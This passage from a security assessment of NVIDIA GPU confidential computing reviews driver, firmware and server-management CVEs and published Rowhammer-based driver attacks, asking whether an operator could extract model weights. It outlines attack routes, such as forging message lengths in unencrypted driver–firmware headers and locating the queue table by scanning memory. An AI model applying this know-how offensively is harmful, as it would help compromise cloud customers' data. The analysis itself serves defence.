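**The outside route** starts with data instead of a program. The driver constantly reads messages and status reports from the GPU, and in confidential mode these pass through memory that the host can change. If the driver uses a value, such as a message's length, without checking it, whoever controls that value may be able to corrupt the driver's memory. That could be the operator or someone who has compromised the GPU itself, for instance through a firmware flaw.

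This route matters more than the other for confidential mode because the operator can take it. Bulletins are also less likely to describe it. On an ordinary server, a host administrator gains nothing by feeding bad data to a driver, since the administrator already controls the whole machine. So a vendor could reasonably treat the missing check as a minor bug and never assign it a CVE number.

### Flaws in the guest driver

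Some driver flaws can be ruled out by operating system. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24191* describes a flaw in the Windows driver, and NVIDIA names only Windows as affected, so the flaw does not affect a virtual machine that runs Linux. This is the only firm conclusion about the flaws in this group.

**CVE-2026-24190** is an example of the inside route. In CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026), NVIDIA says that "a user could cause improper access to GPU resources" through the kernel part of the driver, and that the possible results include code execution. A program in the virtual machine could probably use the flaw to reach other programs' data, but nothing in the description suggests that the operator could trigger it.

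**CVE-2026-24187** is more worrying because NVIDIA reveals less about it. This use-after-free flaw affects Tesla drivers older than the May 2026 fixes, so a customer's confidential virtual machine could well contain it. According to its CVSS vector, an attack is easy, needs only an ordinary account, and can cause damage across a security boundary. An assessor can infer that the flaw can be exploited from inside the virtual machine.

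It is unclear from the record whether the operator can reach the flaw from outside, because NVIDIA writes only that "an attacker" could cause the use-after-free and does not identify which part of the driver contains it. The operator cannot reach the flaw if it is in code that handles requests from local programs, but might be able to if it is in code that handles messages from the GPU. Nobody outside NVIDIA can tell from the record whether confidential mode uses that part of the driver, either.

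**CVE-2026-65152**, from NVIDIA's bulletin 5950 of December 2026, lets an attacker change read-only memory shared with "the host". Schock reports that the cause is a faulty permission check in the driver. The flaw might break the isolation directly if "host" has its confidential computing meaning, the untrusted machine outside the customer's virtual machine. But GPU programmers also use "host" for the CPU side of a computer, and in that sense the memory could lie entirely inside the virtual machine.

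Either way, the attack starts with a local program that has access to the GPU's device interfaces, so an operator without such a program in the virtual machine cannot begin it. An attack from inside the virtual machine is probably possible, especially where containers have GPU access. The fixed versions are 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04, with a separate fix, 620.70.10, for Tesla cards on the R620 branch. The affected products include Tesla drivers, so customers with confidential virtual machines need the update.

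Schock also mentions two flaws that researchers published in November 2026 under the names NvRoot and ForgePtr. Both are in NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules, which Gu and colleagues ran inside a confidential virtual machine in their tests. This answers the question of where the flaws are, but answering the other three requires the researchers' own technical accounts.

The table gives the verdict for each flaw. "Inferred" means inferred from the architecture.

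| Flaw | Location, as NVIDIA states it | Could the operator use it to get the weights? | Could a program inside the virtual machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47574 | vGPU manager | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| CVE-2026-24201 | vGPU manager | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| CVE-2025-23284 | vGPU manager | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| CVE-2025-23285 | vGPU manager | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
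| CVE-2026-24191 | Windows driver | Not on Linux (stated by NVIDIA) | Not on Linux (stated by NVIDIA) |
| CVE-2026-24198 | Linux driver | Unknown | Only with rights that already expose them (inferred) |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Windows and Linux drivers | Unknown | Probably (inferred) |
| CVE-2026-24187 | Linux driver | Unknown | Probably (inferred) |
| CVE-2026-65152 | Linux driver | Unknown | Probably (inferred) |

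All the "unknown" verdicts are in the operator's column. NVIDIA could resolve most of them by adding one sentence to each entry on whether data from outside the virtual machine can trigger the flaw.

### Published attacks on the driver from the GPU side

Researchers at the University of Toronto have tested part of the outside route, using a GPU they corrupted through Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips. When a program reads one row of memory cells often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such flips on an NVIDIA GPU. It used them to make AI models less accurate, which does not give an attacker control of the machine.

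In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a program with no special rights on an RTX A6000 workstation card. The program flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use, and so gained access to all of the GPU's memory. It could then read other programs' cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. The researchers also changed a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's software libraries, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

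In the final stage of the experiment, which is the most relevant to drivers, the researchers tried to reach the rest of the computer from the GPU while the IOMMU was on. The IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, restricted the GPU to the buffers that the driver had set aside for communication. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption* (2026), comparable attacks from the same period needed the IOMMU to be off.

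Control of the communication buffers was enough to attack the host. The driver was written as if only trusted parts of the GPU could write there, so it used the stated length of a message without checking it. A false length made the driver write past the end of its own buffer, which the researchers used to gain full administrator rights on the host. They found dozens of other places where the driver uses values from the GPU unchecked. In some of these, the source code contains a check, but only for debugging, and the released driver leaves it out.

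The weakness in the driver doesn't depend on Rowhammer, which was only used to get into the GPU. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by simulating the bit flips on two other GPUs where they had seen no real ones, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card. The attack on the driver worked on both. It also worked across driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. Anyone who could make a GPU send false messages by some other means could presumably attack the driver in the same way.

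The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA in November 2025. They say NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, which would not fix the driver. They recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, copy it to a private buffer and check it before use. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has since made this change, but the kernel modules' source code is public, so a programmer could look for the new checks.

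At first, owners could stop the Rowhammer stage by turning on error correction, which repairs a single flipped bit and detects two. Lin and colleagues ran their attack with it off, and reported that two cloud providers also left it off by default on such cards. But in August 2026, Toronto researchers published a stronger attack, GPUThor. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that, with error correction off, GPUThor caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

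With error correction on, running GPUThor on an A6000 for one day caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair. Each of them stopped every program on the GPU until it was reset. The card also "corrected" one other error to a wrong value without warning. The Next Web reports that the researchers gained administrator rights on all four cards with error correction on, while The Hacker News mentions only the A6000.

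GPUThor reused GPUBreach's code for that last stage, which suggests that the weakness was still present in whatever driver version the researchers tested.

### Would these attacks work in confidential mode?

Lin and colleagues list confidential mode as "Unknown" in their table of settings where GPUBreach applies. There are good reasons to doubt that the whole attack would work in that mode.

None of the cards on which the researchers flipped bits has a confidential mode, because they all predate Hopper. The H100 also uses a different kind of memory, HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers found no flips on either. Flips may still be possible, because NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect, and GPUThor defeated a protection that had worked against every earlier GPU attack.

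Confidential mode also adds obstacles after the first stage. Gu and colleagues explain that once a program on the GPU uses the protected region of memory, the hardware stops it from reaching unprotected memory. A program with a corrupted page table would therefore probably trigger an error instead of reaching the driver's buffers. GPUBreach also found unchecked values in the GPU's memory fault reports, but in confidential mode the GPU encrypts and authenticates those reports, so the operator cannot forge them.

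However, the operator may not need Rowhammer. The host can write directly to the unencrypted headers of messages between the driver and the GSP firmware, and the length value that GPUBreach falsified is in such a header. Gu and colleagues used driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, both within the range in which GPUBreach worked.

Before using a message, the driver verifies its checksum and confirms that nobody has altered its encrypted contents. It is unclear whether these checks would catch a false length from a hostile host. If they would not, an operator might be able to corrupt the kernel of a confidential virtual machine and from there get the weights. Neither team reports testing this, so the verdict is "unknown".

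This seems the most important open question about NVIDIA's driver and confidential mode, and it should be inexpensive to answer. A laboratory with one H100 could send malformed messages to a driver in a confidential virtual machine and see whether the driver rejects them. NVIDIA could answer it sooner by stating which driver version, if any, first checked these values.

### Are most driver flaws irrelevant?

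The operator of a confidential computing service could argue that customers should ignore most entries in the driver bulletins. Many of the flaws are in the vGPU manager or the Windows driver, and others only cause crashes. Nearly all of the rest can be exploited only with a local account, which the operator does not have. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes flaws exploited from within the virtual machine, so even a serious flaw of this kind would not count as a failure of confidential mode.

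This argument is right about most of the entries, and none of the flaws in the table clearly lets the operator break confidential mode. But the argument is weaker as advice, for three reasons.

A driver flaw that gives a limited account administrator rights exposes everything in the virtual machine, and the encryption around the machine does not prevent this. For a customer trying to protect model weights, the exposure matters regardless of whose threat model failed. Confidential mode also makes the driver a more attractive target, because it closes off the easier ways to get the same data.

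Host software also accounts for a smaller share of the flaws than the argument suggests. In the September 2026 bulletin, 98 of the 114 flaws were in the driver or its firmware. According to Security NEXT, the mistakes involved include reading and writing outside a buffer, integer overflows and confusion between data types. Malformed data can often trigger mistakes like these. Some of the 98 are surely specific to Windows or to features that confidential mode turns off, but nobody has published a breakdown.

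Finally, "local" in a CVSS vector describes the attack the vendor considered. GPUBreach shows that the same driver can also be vulnerable to data from the GPU, and a vendor who scores flaws for ordinary systems has little reason to look for this weakness.

Ignoring driver CVEs is a worse mistake than assuming that every one breaks the isolation. Customers can update the guest driver themselves, and installing a fix is usually less work than finding out whether a vaguely described flaw matters.

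The four questions are more useful for deciding how quickly to act. A flaw that exists only in host software is a reason to ask the operator about patching, but not to stop work. If exploiting a guest-driver flaw requires running a program inside the virtual machine, the fix can wait for the next planned update, provided that virtual machine runs only the company's own trusted software. If data from the host or the GPU can trigger a flaw, the company should stop sending weights to any machine without the fix, because it cannot make a copied model secret again.

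## Which GPU firmware flaws threaten the isolation

A flaw in the GPU's firmware can be more dangerous to confidential mode than one in the guest driver, because the operator has more ways to reach it. The operator can attack the firmware without running a program inside the customer's virtual machine, by sending traffic to the GPU over PCIe, resetting it or installing a different VBIOS.

The rest of the isolation also depends on firmware. It negotiates encryption keys with the driver, blocks the host from the GPU's memory and registers, wipes the device between customers and produces the measurements for attestation. Someone who controlled this code could read the model weights while the GPU's attestation reports still showed nothing wrong.

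Attestation would not necessarily catch flaws in GPU firmware. A firmware measurement covers the code the GPU loaded, so it does not change if an attacker exploits a bug in genuine, signed firmware that is already running. Attestation can identify firmware with a known flaw, but it can't rule out that someone has exploited an unknown one.

No CVE in NVIDIA's GPU firmware is publicly known to have broken confidential mode. However, press reports on the firmware flaws NVIDIA fixed in September 2026 are too vague to show whether any of those flaws could do so.

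### How each stage checks the next

The H100 starts its firmware in stages, and each stage checks the signature on the next. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes the order, based partly on a post on NVIDIA's developer forum. It is the first version of the IBM and Ohio State University study that became *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* in 2026.

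1. **An external chip checks the FSP's firmware.** On boards that have one, this is the CEC1736, a security controller made by Microchip.
2. **The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware.** The boot ROM is permanent code inside the GPU, so an attacker who defeated the external chip would still have to get past it.
3. **The FSP checks the first GSP code.** The guest driver tells the FSP where to find this code in memory and supplies a hash, a public key and a signature.
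4. **The first GSP code checks the main GSP firmware.** Both come with the driver, so NVIDIA can update them without changing anything stored on the board.
5. **The GSP checks and starts SEC2,** the security processor that decrypts some traffic and wipes memory. This happens out of sight inside the GPU, and the researchers assume that it also relies on an NVIDIA signature.

The researchers do not say where the VBIOS fits in this sequence, although attestation measures it. They also found that NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the processor that turns on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, while a 2023 presentation describes the FSP as doing both. This discrepancy does not affect customers in normal operation, since both processors are trusted. But until NVIDIA clarifies which processor is responsible, an assessor should treat a serious flaw in either one as a possible threat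 to attestation.

The table shows what a serious flaw at each stage might allow. The outcomes are inferences from what each component does, and nobody has publicly demonstrated them on a GPU in confidential mode.

| Stage | What a serious flaw might allow | Who can install a fix |
|---|---|---|
| External chip | Little on its own, because the FSP's boot ROM repeats the check | Unclear |
| FSP boot ROM | Unsigned FSP firmware, and through it control of the later stages | Nobody, on chips already made |
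| FSP firmware | Altered GSP firmware, and perhaps false attestation reports | The operator |
| GSP boot ROM | False attestation, because the attestation key depends on a start-up process that begins here | Nobody, on chips already made |
| GSP firmware | Theft of the session keys, which would let the host decrypt traffic | The customer, by updating the driver |
| SEC2 firmware | Exposure of data that it decrypts, or memory left unwiped | Unclear |
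| VBIOS | Unsafe device settings | The operator |

A boot ROM flaw would be the hardest to deal with. NVIDIA might be able to block the route to it by updating the firmware that loads after the boot ROM. If not, the company could revoke the certificates of the affected chips so that they fail attestation. This would protect customers who check for revoked certificates, but the operator would own expensive GPUs that nobody could use for confidential work.

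The researchers could not find out how NVIDIA delivers SEC2 firmware updates, so a customer can't know in advance whether a fix would arrive with the driver or depend on the operator.

### Three disclosed flaws in Hopper systems

Three published flaws affect firmware or chip settings in HGX systems, which are NVIDIA's eight-GPU baseboards. The second and third also affect DGX systems, which are NVIDIA's complete servers.

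| Flaw | Component | What the attacker needs | Stated result | Score | Fixed version for Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0141 | VBIOS | A tenant's access to the GPU, with high privileges | Denial of service | 6.8 | 1.6.0 |
| CVE-2025-23301 | VBIOS | Local access with low privileges | Denial of service | 4.2 | Later than 1.7.1 |
| CVE-2025-23302 | LS10, an NVSwitch chip | Local access with low privileges | Denial of service | 4.2 | Not established |

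A customer could use **CVE-2024-0141** to attack the machine, whereas confidential mode is mainly concerned with attacks by the machine on the customer. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025), NVIDIA describes an attacker with "tenant level GPU access" who writes to an "unsupported registry", which may mean a hardware register, and leaves the GPU in a bad state. The flaw's weakness class, CWE-782, covers driver commands that lack a proper permission check.

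Availability is the only impact behind the flaw's CVSS score of 6.8. The vector rates the damage to confidentiality and integrity as "none", so on the published description the flaw does not threaten the weights. The description does not cover whether the bad state survives a reset. If it does, one customer could cause an outage for the next, but this would not break the isolation.

The fix is in firmware version 1.6.0, according to the UAE Cyber Security Council, and the operator has to install it. The flaw is easy to miss because no title in NVIDIA's list of bulletins up to March 2025 mentions the VBIOS. Its bulletin is listed as "NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU HMC", after the management controller. That bulletin, dated 4 March 2025, also covers CVE-2024-0114, a more severe flaw in the controller.

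**CVE-2025-23301 and CVE-2025-23302** sound much more alarming because they involve debug access. This access lets engineers stop a processor, inspect its memory and change its settings while developing a chip, and manufacturers normally lock it before sale. On a GPU in confidential mode, full debug access could bypass the firewall because it works from inside the chip. NVIDIA disclosed in September 2025 that wrong settings in the VBIOS and the LS10 "could enable an attacker to set an unsafe debug access level".

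NVIDIA nevertheless names only denial of service as a consequence. The vector in Tenable's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) also lists a low loss of integrity, but no loss of confidentiality. The LS10 flaw has the same vector. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-23302* attributes that vector to NIST, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA considered and ruled out a leak. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) shows that NVIDIA chose the weakness class, CWE-1244, "Internal Asset Exposed to Unsafe Debug Access Level or State", which can expose data, depending on the asset.

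If the debug level let an attacker read GPU memory, the confidentiality rating would be "high" and the same formula would give a score of 7.0 instead of 4.2.

The assessor can still narrow the risk by checking which component each flaw is in. The LS10 flaw is harmless to a customer with a single H100, whose isolation does not rely on the NVSwitch chips. If a customer has eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode, someone with debug access to an NVSwitch might be able to see or disturb the unencrypted data that crosses it, though the published description does not confirm this. The VBIOS flaw matters to both customers because every GPU has a VBIOS.

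The VBIOS flaw and, in Protected PCIe mode, the LS10 flaw probably do not threaten the isolation, but this is unconfirmed. It would help if NVIDIA said what the unsafe debug level gives access to and whether confidential mode locks it. It would also help to know whether attestation reveals the setting, as it does for the developer variant CC-DevTools.

CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists Hopper versions 1.7.1 and earlier as affected. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* lists Blackwell versions 1.2.0 and earlier, but only in a title that the site labels as written by a language model. NVIDIA's bulletin 5674 is a better source for the Blackwell version number.

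These numbers also do not match the ones customers see in attestation. The affected versions have numbers like "1.7.1", which seem to refer to the firmware package for the whole board. The VBIOS has its own number, such as 96.00.61.00.01 on the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested. The operator or NVIDIA has to supply the VBIOS number that goes with each package.

### The firmware flaws of September 2026

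Some of the 98 driver flaws in the bulletin of 30 September 2026 are in firmware, but their effects are harder to assess. Security NEXT lists code execution, data leaks and tampering among the possible results for the whole group, but does not match results to components, so its account does not show whether a given firmware flaw could leak data or only crash the GPU.

Who has to act on a firmware flaw depends on which processor runs the firmware. If all the flaws are in the GSP, customers can fix them by installing a new driver. Flaws in the FSP or the VBIOS might need a board update from the operator, in which case a customer with the newest driver could still be exposed. An assessor should therefore check whether the fix for each entry that mentions firmware in NVIDIA's bulletin 5861 is a driver version or something else.

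HardverFokusz.hu names 615.71.09 as one of the fixed Linux drivers. The article is for owners of older cards, none of which has a confidential mode, so it is not a safe guide for an H100 or B200. Customers can probably get the earlier fixes by installing one of the patched drivers from December 2026, because later releases in a branch normally keep them. This would not fix any flaw that needs a board update.

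NVIDIA's secure firmware has had a serious flaw in at least one related product, the DGX Spark desktop computer. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* describes CVE-2025-33187, a flaw in the computer's SROOT firmware with a severity score of 9.3. A privileged attacker could use it to reach protected areas of the chip and perhaps run code or read data. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists three less severe SROOT flaws that could leak or alter data. heise online's *Nvidia DGX Spark, NeMo* reported no known attacks at the time.

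A cloud operator is in much the same position as that privileged attacker, so a comparable flaw in an H100 would seriously weaken confidential mode. But the DGX Spark has a different chip, and there is no public evidence that the H100 shares the faulty code.

### What the IBM and Ohio State researchers reported

The most detailed public findings about this firmware come from the IBM and Ohio State study, whose 2025 version gives no CVE numbers for them. The researchers examined six paths. They instrumented NVIDIA's drivers and also looked at the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could.

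| Path | Protection found | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Encrypted and authenticated contents | Message headers, queue headers and a table of memory addresses |
| Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP | Encrypted data | The time each transfer takes |
| Unified Virtual Memory | Signed set-up commands, then encrypted commands | The set-up queue, though tampering should cause only an outage |
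| Memory wiping | Signed commands | The commands, which are readable, and the signals that confirm completion |
| Memory fault reports | Encrypted and authenticated reports | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| CUDA, which carries the weights | Inferred from the keys that the software requests | Unknown |

The leaks mostly exposed information about activity, such as the timing and size of the driver's commands, rather than customers' data.

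The address table is the most useful leak for an attacker. Its 129 entries give the locations of the message queues, and the first entry is the table's own address. A hostile host can find the table by scanning memory one 4,096-byte page at a time for a page that begins with its own address. The host can then find every message header. When a command takes up more than one queue element, the host can often guess the command from the number of elements.

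This also makes GPUBreach's false message length more practical to try in confidential mode, because the operator would first have to find the header. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and other queue data as well as the message contents, which would hide the information. Authenticating the same data would also let the driver detect changes.

The timing leak is less worrying because an observer could use it to distinguish large memory transfers from small ones, but not to read them. Among 4,394 transfers timed during the life of one virtual machine, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. Making every command take the same time would remove the signal, and adding random delays would obscure it.

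In the register scan, confidential mode cut the number of locations that returned non-zero values from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is reassuring about what an operator could read. The scanning program did not try to write to the registers, so the scan doesn't show whether an operator could change them. Writing to the wrong register might do more harm than reading it.

NVIDIA should be able to fix most of these weaknesses through ordinary driver releases, and it has already made one such change. Earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key that also had another use, but by 2025 the driver had a separate key for wiping. The paper does not connect this change to the researchers' report.

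The signals that confirm a memory wipe may be harder to protect because SEC2, which sends them, can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The researchers do not know why NVIDIA designed it this way, or whether new firmware could add encryption. If a host forged such a signal, the driver might reuse memory that still held old data. This would probably matter most between programs in the same virtual machine, since a reset wipes the GPU between customers.

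The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but neither version of the study describes a reply. The 2026 version is weak evidence that the flaws remain in current drivers, because its tests used the same two drivers as the 2025 version. Repeating the tests on an R595 or R620 driver would show what NVIDIA has changed since.

The two versions differ in three ways that affect fixes:

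- **Queue pointers.** The 2025 version treats the readable queue headers mainly as an information leak. The 2026 version adds the risk that a host changes the pointers, which makes a fix more urgent.
- **Several GPUs.** In 2025, confidential mode on the H100 worked with only one GPU. The 2026 version covers Protected PCIe mode, which needs at least VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01, driver 570 and CUDA 12.8. The H100s in the 2025 tests had an older VBIOS, so a customer with similar machines would have needed the operator to update the boards first.
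- **CUDA.** The 2026 version separates the data that CUDA sends into five types, including model weights, program code and launch settings, and suggests how NVIDIA might protect each one. It still describes these suggestions as speculation.

The CUDA gap is the most important one for a company with secret weights, because the weights travel along the path of which the researchers saw the least. NVIDIA could close the gap by publishing the relevant source code or letting an outside laboratory inspect it.

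### Would safer programming languages help?

Many firmware flaws come from the use of languages such as C, in which a small mistake can let a program read or write memory that it should not access. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. The tools for SPARK, a version of the Ada language unrelated to the DGX Spark, can go further and prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors and meets its written specification.

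NVIDIA has adopted the SPARK programming language for some security-critical firmware and described the work in a case study with AdaCore, the company that sells the tools. Using SPARK is sensible, but a supplier's case study is weak evidence about any particular GPU. An assessor would need to know which firmware on the H100 or B200 is written in SPARK, what NVIDIA has proved about it, and whether ordinary C code runs beside it with the same privileges. The 2025 version of the IBM and Ohio State study does not identify the language of any of the H100's firmware.

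A memory-safe language would prevent several of the types of mistake that Security NEXT lists for the September 2026 bulletin, or turn them into crashes, which are much better for the customer than leaks. But the list covers drivers and firmware together, so it does not show how many firmware flaws such a language would have prevented.

Two of the three Hopper flaws came from wrong debug settings, and the third seems to have come from a missing permission check. None looks like a memory error, so rewriting the code in Rust probably wouldn't have prevented them. A proof in SPARK might have caught them, but only if someone had specified that debug access must stay locked and that tenants must not write to that setting.

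Better evidence would be an outside review of the code and a list of the firmware components that NVIDIA has proved correct, with the properties it proved. A record of flaws in those components before and after the change of programming language would also help, though a fall in the count could mean that fewer people were looking. Until such evidence is public, the choice of language is not a good reason to delay a firmware update.

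## When flaws in server management software matter

A flaw in management software can give an attacker the same control over a GPU server as the cloud operator has. NVIDIA designed confidential mode to withstand a hostile operator, so such a flaw alone should not expose the model weights. But it can give the attacker the access needed to exploit a flaw in the GPU's firmware.

### What management software can do to a server

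The baseboard management controller (BMC) on a server's motherboard has its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to manage servers remotely. Someone who logs in can use a virtual screen and keyboard for the server, switch the power on and off, and update the firmware of the server and its GPUs. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, warns that this access "can be catastrophic" in the wrong hands.

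At a large site, fleet tools log in to the BMCs automatically. NVIDIA's tool for this is the NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo), which uses the standard Redfish management interface. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* lists the operations that every BMC must let NICo perform, which include controlling the power, changing the boot order, turning Secure Boot on or off and installing firmware.

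| Software | What it manages | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | One server | Cut the power, change start-up settings, install firmware |
| HMC | The GPU baseboard in one server | Reset GPUs, install baseboard firmware |
| NICo | All the servers at a site | Do the same to many servers, and change which GPUs can communicate |
| Unified Fabric Manager | The InfiniBand network between servers | Change which servers can communicate |

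Confidential mode is meant to keep these tools away from customer data inside the GPU. On the H100, it also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips, according to Nertney. NVIDIA's slides, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, show the remaining management traffic going to the FSP, which allows only limited actions such as a reset. Disabling JTAG may reduce the risk from CVE-2025-23301, the VBIOS flaw that sets an unsafe debug level, but NVIDIA has not said whether the flaw involves JTAG, and Nertney's paper predates the disclosure by two years.

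A management controller can also turn confidential mode off, but the change takes effect only after a GPU reset, which wipes the memory. An intruder therefore can't turn off the protection and then read the weights.

### Flaws in the management controllers

The table lists the main published cases, including two in fleet tools. The operator has to install all the fixes.

| Flaw | Published | Component | What the attacker needs | Score | Fixed version |
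|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-25531 | September 2023 | DGX H100 BMC | Not specified | 9.8 | 23.08.18 |
| CVE-2023-31024 | January 2024 | DGX A100 BMC | Network access | 9.8 | 00.22.05 |
| CVE-2024-0114 | March 2025 | Hopper HGX HMC | Administrator rights on the BMC | 8.1 | Later than 1.5.0 |
| CVE-2024-54085 | March 2025 | AMI MegaRAC BMC firmware | Network access | 10.0 | Depends on the server maker |
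| CVE-2025-23337 | September 2025 | HMC in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems | Administrator rights on the BMC | 6.7 | Not established |
| CVE-2026-24170 | August 2026 | Unified Fabric Manager | Access to a nearby network | 8.8 | Not established |
| CVE-2026-65113 | September 2026 | NICo | Network access | 9.8 | 2.0 |

The oldest flaw in the table affected the DGX H100, which supports confidential mode. *CVE-2023-25531* (2023), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes poor protection of login credentials in the machine's BMC. In January 2024, NVIDIA fixed eleven firmware flaws in the DGX A100, three of them critical, according to BeyondMachines' *Nvidia releases patches for DGX A100 system*. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31024* (2024) describes one of the eleven, in the program that provides the BMC's virtual screen and keyboard. An attacker could corrupt that program's memory by sending a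 network packet, without logging in. The A100 has no confidential mode, so this flaw is mainly a warning about BMCs in general.

**CVE-2024-54085** is the most important case because attackers have used it. The flaw is in MegaRAC SPx, BMC firmware that AMI sells to server makers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) says that an attacker without an account can bypass the login through the Redfish interface. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active attacks. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act.

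According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue. The listing confirms that attackers target these controllers but doesn't identify the victims, so it is unclear whether any GPU servers were attacked. A customer who wants to know whether the flaw affected a rented machine has to ask the operator which BMC firmware the machine uses.

After examining the DGX H100's BMC, NVIDIA warned that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring and that an intruder's foothold in one can be difficult or even impossible to detect. An operator that patches a BMC late therefore can't be sure that nobody broke in before the patch.

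**CVE-2024-0114** is a flaw in the HMC, the controller on the GPU baseboard. A BMC administrator could use it to gain administrator access to the HMC, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025). GCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists Hopper HGX firmware versions from 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 as affected. Confidential mode already treats both controllers as untrusted, so the flaw does not break its isolation, but an intruder in the BMC could use it to get closer to the GPUs.

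NVIDIA disclosed the same type of flaw in Blackwell systems in September 2025. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes it in the same words as the Hopper flaw, apart from the product names, but gives it a score of 6.7 instead of 8.1. The scores differ mainly because the CVSS scope is "changed" for the Hopper flaw and "unchanged" for the Blackwell flaw. With a changed scope, the Blackwell flaw would score 8.2, so its lower score is not evidence that Blackwell was safer. Since the barrier between the controllers has failed in both generations, an assessor should assume that anyone who controls the BMC can also control the HMC.

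### Flaws in fleet tools

A flaw in NICo could expose many servers at once. The most serious one found so far, CVE-2026-65113, is a set of hard-coded credentials, which are login details written into the software itself. Someone who extracts them from one copy may be able to use them on another. Security NEXT reports that the flaw affects every version up to 1.9. The bulletin of 22 September 2026 also covers a missing login check on an important function, a flaw that lets attackers insert database commands, and faulty certificate checks.

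NVIDIA fixed these flaws in version 2.0. Version 2.1 also strengthens how the tool manages credentials, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

How far an intruder could get depends partly on how NICo handles passwords. According to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*, NICo manages BMC credentials "per site" and boot firmware credentials "per device". This suggests that one stolen BMC password might work on every server at a site.

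NICo also keeps the site's inventory of firmware versions. An intruder who could alter that inventory might make an unpatched server look patched, and the operator could then unknowingly give a customer false information. GPU attestation is better evidence than the inventory because the GPU signs the report itself. NICo erases GPU memory between customers, but confidential mode does not rely on this because the GPU's own firmware wipes the memory.

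**Unified Fabric Manager** (UFM) configures InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers. According to NVIDIA's *FAQs*, NICo relies on UFM to divide the network into partitions that separate customers. NVIDIA announced vulnerabilities in UFM on 25 August 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026).

Son (2026), in *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark*, describes five UFM flaws, none with confirmed attacks at the time:

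- **CVE-2026-24170** (8.8) lets an attacker get past the web interface's authorisation checks and perhaps run code.
- **CVE-2026-24169** (8.0) lets a logged-in attacker inject code through the interface that manages plugins.
- **CVE-2026-24167 and CVE-2026-24168** (both 6.8) come from poor handling of input in the tools for user management and diagnostics.
- **CVE-2026-24166** is a hard-coded cryptographic key in the software that manages login sessions.

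NVIDIA's description of CVE-2026-24170 refers to "an authenticated user", but the severity vector in stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* lists no required privileges. The published score of 8.8 matches the vector, and would drop to 8.0 if the attack required an ordinary account. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, operators should assume that an attacker doesn't need an account.

GPU confidential mode does not encrypt traffic between servers. Gu and colleagues describe software encryption as the normal protection for data that leaves a confidential virtual machine over the network. If a company splits a model across several servers and encrypts the connections, an intruder who has broken into UFM can cut the connections but should not be able to read the data. If the company leaves the connections unencrypted for speed, the intruder might be able to expose parts of the model just by changing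 a partition.

Some flaws in fleet software can only disrupt a service. Markovic (2026), in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, reports one such flaw, CVE-2026-47483, in DCGM Exporter, which collects data on GPU health. Hundreds of GPU servers were exposed to it. Operators might miss a failing GPU, but the flaw does not threaten model weights.

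### The Container Toolkit on the host and in the guest

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use GPUs. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists two flaws from July 2025, CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267. NVIDIA fixed them in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which helps set up GPUs in clusters of containers.

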